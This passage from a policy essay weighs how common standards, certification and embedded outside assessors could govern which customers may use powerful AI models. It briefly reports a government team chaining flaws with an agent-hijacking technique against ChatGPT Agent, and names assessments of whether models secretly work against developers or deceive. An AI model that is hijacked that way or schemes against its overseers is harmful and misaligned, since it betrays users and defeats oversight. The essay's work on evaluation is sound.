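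Companies also faced a backlog. The older route normally required an agency to sponsor the application, so a company that lost its sponsor could get stuck, however secure its service was. In 2026 FedRAMP offered some of these companies a temporary route that didn't require a sponsor. The programme also had fewer people to do the work. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that its budget had halved in a year to $11 million and that it had 28 employees left after losing about 50.

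### The 2026 reform and AI services

In June 2026, after a year of pilots, FedRAMP opened a faster route called 20x to all cloud companies. It relies more on measurable and reusable evidence than the old route does. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules become mandatory for everyone in January 2027, and the old route closes to new applicants in June 2027.

The reform also renamed Low, Moderate and High as classes B, C and D, and added a class A for companies working towards a higher class. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026* explains that FedRAMP avoided the word "levels" because the Defense Department has its own impact levels, and that the classes reflect the scope and depth of the assessment material. FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification", to distinguish it from an agency's decision to use a service.

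A company that changes a certified service must sort the change into one of three categories, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Routine recurring changes need no notice. An "adaptive" change brings no substantial new security risk, and the company must report it within 10 business days of finishing it. A "transformative" change may alter earlier judgements about risk, so the company must give notice 30 business days before starting.

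AI access policies could use a similar rule. Anthropic considered Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as the previous version's, although they blocked far fewer requests. Anthropic might therefore call the change in safeguards adaptive, while a regulator might call it transformative and want to test the new filters first. The company would have to explain its choice of category, although the categories wouldn't settle the disagreement.

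In August 2025, FedRAMP, which is housed in the GSA, began prioritising conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely (GSA, 2025). To qualify, a service had to be in demand within government, be on a particular federal purchasing list, and be able to meet the requirements of a FedRAMP pilot within two months. The pilot's second phase, which was open to these services, produced its first authorisations on 6 March 2026.

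None of those three conditions concerns dangerous abilities. FedRAMP assesses whether a service protects the government's data, so a certified chatbot could keep a ministry's files safe while helping another customer write an exploit. A ministry also can't tell from the certification whether the model will analyse malware or refuse.

Reusing an approval also assumes that the second agency gets much the same service as the first. One agency might use a model to summarise documents, while another lets it run code and search a network for hours. The cloud service may be equally secure in both cases, but testing the model as a summariser would show little about what it could do on the network.

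### A model's ability depends on its budget

The comparison with CVSS also fails here, because the CVSS base score rates qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users' systems. A model's measured ability changes with its tools and, as the simulated network attack showed, with its computing budget.

The budget can even change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose model A completes an attack in 30% of attempts with 10 million tokens and 35% with 100 million, while model B goes from 20% to 60%. An evaluator using the smaller budget would rank A as more dangerous, and one using the larger budget would rank B higher.

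CVSS avoids a similar problem by assuming that the attacker already knows everything about the flaw. An AI evaluator can't assume unlimited computing, because nobody could run that test. A fixed computing budget would make models comparable on the day of the test, but the results would understate the danger as computing became cheaper and tools improved.

Publishing results at several budgets, with the tools listed beside each, would be better. An agency could then look up the results for the budget and tools it planned to give its staff, and a regulator could look up the results for those it expected a well-funded attacker to have.

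## Who would write and maintain a common standard, and what are the objections?

FIRST maintains the scoring system for software flaws, and a government office runs FedRAMP. Nobody maintains a common standard for AI access policies. Several organisations could, but the quicker ones mostly depend on AI companies or the White House, and the more independent ones are slow.

| Candidate | Authority | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
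|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US center formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary agreements with developers | Tests models before release | Independent of companies, but under White House pressure | Can work to a company's release date |
| ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | None, unless a law or contract adopts a standard | Decades of risk management, mostly outside frontier AI | Many parties have to agree | ISO reviews its standards every 5 years, IEC every 3 to 12 |
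| European standards bodies | Their standards can carry legal weight under the AI Act | Similar to ISO and IEC | Many parties have to agree | Slow, for the same reason |
| Frontier Model Forum | None over its members | Its members build the models | Low, as an industry body | Can publish when its members agree |
| International network of government AI institutes | None of its own | Members such as Britain's institute test frontier models | Independent of companies, but not of governments | Countries have to agree |
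| The body Demis Hassabis proposed | Voluntary at first, later able to keep models off the US market | Would hire specialists and work with national laboratories | Mostly industry money, with federal oversight | Might update its tests every quarter |

The US center's main strength is technical skill. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The flaws seemed useless to an attacker on their own, but the staff combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let someone impersonate users on websites they had logged into.

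But the center can't require developers to take part, and in June officials told it to stop publishing its comparisons. OpenAI still wants the center to oversee frontier AI. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's position with the executive order, which put the NSA in charge of evaluating risks.

European standards bodies can gain legal influence more easily. The AI Act lets companies rely on the Code of Practice until a European harmonised standard exists. The law would then presume that a company following that standard complied with the Act.

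The candidates have published parts of a vocabulary. ISO has a list of risk-management terms, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of threshold, and the EU's Code calls for "appropriate access" for evaluators without defining it. The AI Evaluator Forum, which is not in the table, has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. None of them appears to have published common terms for describing which customers may use which abilities.

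### A self-regulator for AI

In July 2026, Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a new US body modelled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. FINRA is an industry-funded organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government oversight. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

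The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret.

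Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlighted that the proposed body would also have the power to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. A body with that much influence would need protection from the companies paying for it, one of which Hassabis runs. The proposal doesn't specify how many board seats the independent experts would have or who would appoint them.

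Raising the thresholds as models improve could also exempt older models that could do as much damage as before. For example, if the body raised the minimum score for Frontier-class from 60 to 80, a model that scores 70 would become exempt. Hassabis wants regular updates but doesn't explain what would happen to older models.

The main weakness for access policies is that a model either passes or fails. A model might be safe enough for 200 vetted hospitals but not for the public, and one pass mark for the whole US market couldn't reflect that. The body would need to issue a separate result for each release condition.

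### What existing standards could contribute

A new body could build on existing work. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk-management standards.

Frameworks and standards follow the same broad steps: assigning responsibility for managing risk, assessing the risks, choosing safeguards and providing for updates. They differ more in how they carry out each step.

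| Stage | International standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | A process for finding all reasonably foreseeable risks | Mostly a fixed list, such as cyber and biological risks |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences | Thresholds based mainly on what a model can do |
| Analysing risks | Several methods that complement each other | Mainly tests of the model, sometimes with quick tests that trigger deeper ones |
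| Choosing safeguards | Reasons for each choice, a plan, and a check of the remaining risk | Specific measures such as misuse filters and staged release, but rarely a plan for carrying them out |

The aviation standard allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying, whereas AI companies mostly describe a disaster in words. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the same tier meant the same amount of risk in two fields, even within one company.

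The standards and AI companies use some terms differently. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing the results of an analysis with the criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. AI companies use "evaluation" for a test of a model, which comes one stage earlier. A regulator that asked for "the evaluation" might receive a table of test scores when it wanted the company's decision and reasons.

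Existing standards define "risk" differently. ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the medical-device standard defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Whoever writes a common AI standard would have to choose between them, and the medical-device definition looks more useful to a government, which cares more about harm to the public than about a company's objectives.

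The medical standard also has a rule that AI developers could adopt. A manufacturer may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences between the devices could affect the risk. AI companies also rely on results from earlier models, but Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether they make the same check.

The general standards don't explicitly cover serious-incident reporting, and they rarely provide for outside stress-testing. They also change slowly. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, and at that rate it would publish around 50 between two ISO reviews. An international standard is therefore better suited to defining terms that should stay the same, such as "risk", "baseline" and "release condition", while a body that works faster could maintain the tests.

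### What OpenAI and Anthropic would standardise

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for US law in June 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would build on the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) proposed its Advanced AI Framework, which would give the government more ways to act against a dangerous model.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
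|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; misalignment; AI that improves itself | Cyber; biological weapons; loss of control; automated research and development |
| Public documents | Safety framework and transparency reports | Safety framework, system cards, and a risk report at least every six months |
| Outside checks | Annual audits to common standards, periodic assessments by certified organisations, and a government test before public release | At least one independent evaluator, who publishes a review of the risk report |
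| Stopping a release | The government tester could only recommend changes | Several options, including a ban on further releases until the company corrects a violation |
| State laws on the same risks | Congress should override them | Congress should override them only with an equally rigorous federal law |
| Left to companies | Safeguards and the decision to release | Test methods and safeguards, within the company's own framework |

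Under OpenAI's proposal, the government would test a model together with its safeguards, and federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had never had a recognised evaluation. But if the testing center missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. If the center could finish 20 tests a year and companies submitted 30 models, ten could be released without a completed test.

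Both proposals have a gap in their coverage of trusted access. OpenAI's test is due before public release, so a model released only to vetted customers might not need testing. Anthropic would require a system card only when a company releases a model for general access. Its risk reports would cover every model that outsiders use, but a vetted customer might have a new model for almost six months before the next report was due. Anthropic did publish a system card for the restricted Mythos Preview, but its proposal would not have required one.

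Neither company proposes a common record of who gets access. Anthropic does want the government to treat equally capable models alike and, in extreme cases, to be able to restrict access to a model already in use. To apply those rules fairly, officials would need to know whether two companies' models are equally capable and what access each company's customers already have.

### Who checks the claims?

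In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors access to their internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk staff.

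OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, details Transluce's terms, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
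| Subject | Risks, incidents and practices | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Access | Broad, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
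| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Needs Anthropic's approval | Two reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Possible redactions | Narrowly defined | Covered by the approval | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will also get Transluce's full report. These rights help readers judge a report, but readers still can't see the redacted evidence.

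Apollo's rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says it doesn't have this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"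 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the company for setting different terms for each assessor.

Those differences also make the results hard to compare. Earlier in the year, METR had taken a better approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, running the same exercise at four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. Each still had to approve the disclosure of its non-public information, but one team had looked for the same things at all four.

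None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check who gets access to Daybreak. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work on models' behaviour, monitoring and OpenAI's own tests. At Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, so it would struggle to find out how approved customers use Mythos. An auditor of a trusted access programme would need some of that data, perhaps with the customers' names removed.

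Both companies also chose their own assessors. In its June proposal, Anthropic warned that companies might look for the most generous evaluator. It suggested that a government agency rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random, and that a common fund pay them. Transluce avoids one conflict of interest by accepting no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves its staff.

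### Is it too early for a standard?

The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal of the same title, points out that there are no agreed tests for loss of control or for AI that improves itself. Even agreeing on a definition can take years. A 2022 US law required operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later the government had not settled which incidents count.

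Khan, who works at the Institute for Security + Technology, is especially worried that Congress might override state laws before the federal tests and assessors exist, which could leave companies with no working rules.

This is a strong argument against setting danger thresholds now, particularly in biology. It's a much weaker argument against a common record of access, since companies already know how many days they keep customer data and whether a rejected applicant can appeal. A standard could begin with facts like these and add test results as testing methods improve, leaving existing laws in place in the meantime.

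### Aiming at the measure

Once a number affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to improve the number without improving anything else. Kaplan raised this problem about perplexity, and it would apply to an access record too.

Suppose a programme rejects 100 of 1,000 applicants, or 10%. If the company then advertises the programme widely and attracts another 1,000 applicants with no chance of getting in, the rejection rate rises to 55%. The programme looks far stricter, though it admits the same 900 people.

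Secret tests make this kind of manipulation harder. Hassabis would use them to measure models' abilities and replace tests that had become too easy. Fake applications would make vetting results harder to manipulate, because a company can't improve its result without catching more impostors. But replacing tests often makes it hard to compare a spring score with an autumn one. The tester could run the old and new tests on the same models for one quarter to show how much of a change in scores came from changing the test.

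### When the minimum becomes the maximum

A company that does more than the standard requires may cut back to save money. If the standard asked programmes to catch 80% of misuse, a company that caught 95% could reduce its monitoring and still comply. Competitors that had only ever done the minimum would have no reason to do more.

Publishing the results as well as the pass mark would reduce this temptation. A customer, or at least a regulator, could see the fall from 95% to 80% and ask about it. This only works if buyers care about the results, and an agency in a hurry may check only that a supplier complies.

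The law can set a maximum more directly. OpenAI proposes that the federal framework replace state laws on the same risks, which would stop states from adding stricter rules. Anthropic proposes that states keep their full powers unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the strictest measures in the framework. Anthropic's approach is safer while nobody knows how good the first federal standard would be.

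### Helping attackers

Some details of an access programme, such as the signs that make a company reject an application, would be useful to a criminal. Assessors who can see those details, or use a model without safeguards, are tempting targets. Anthropic would therefore require assessors to have security in proportion to their access.

A company may also need time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI includes such a delay in its principles for outside assessors. A delay is reasonable if people can still use the flaw to get round a filter, but not if the finding merely embarrasses the company.

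The reply to this objection is to limit the reasons for secrecy. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of any "non-public information", which could cover almost everything the assessors learn. Anthropic's proposal is narrower. Companies could redact trade secrets, information that poses a security risk and anything the law requires them to withhold, and would have to note what kind of information they had removed. The public report should also let readers reach much the same conclusion about the overall risk as someone with all the information. An outside assessor who has seen both versions can check whether it does.

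### The cost to small companies

An audit costs a large company little relative to its revenue. At $1 million, about the average GAO found for a first FedRAMP authorisation, an audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but 20% for one earning $5 million. Large companies might welcome an audit requirement because it would burden their smaller competitors more.

Anthropic and Hassabis would both exempt most small developers, but in different ways. Anthropic's rules would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would not cover a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic acknowledges that training such models may become cheaper and that a threshold based on what a model can do may eventually make more sense.

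Hassabis's benchmarks would cover a small company as soon as its model was capable enough. That would match coverage to the danger better, but small companies would again face the cost of testing. The body could use its industry funding to test their models for free. The access record itself should take little work, since a company with one model and no vetted tier would have very little to fill in.

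### Models that anyone can download

Much of the record doesn't apply to open-weight models, because developers can't control downloaded copies. A standard built around hosted models might make every developer of open models look negligent, or it might exclude those models, as the August framework does.

Hassabis would allow the same tests for open and closed models. For an open model, the important result is what it can do without its safeguards, which users can easily remove. OpenAI's idea of testing a system with its safeguards in place would make an open model look safer than it is. The fields for monitoring and revocation would read "does not apply", which would help an agency compare an open model with a hosted one.

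The objection still holds after release. Hassabis wants developers to fix critical weaknesses that emerge later, but the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. If the tests became compulsory, a model that failed could not go on sale in the US, but Americans could still download it from a server abroad.
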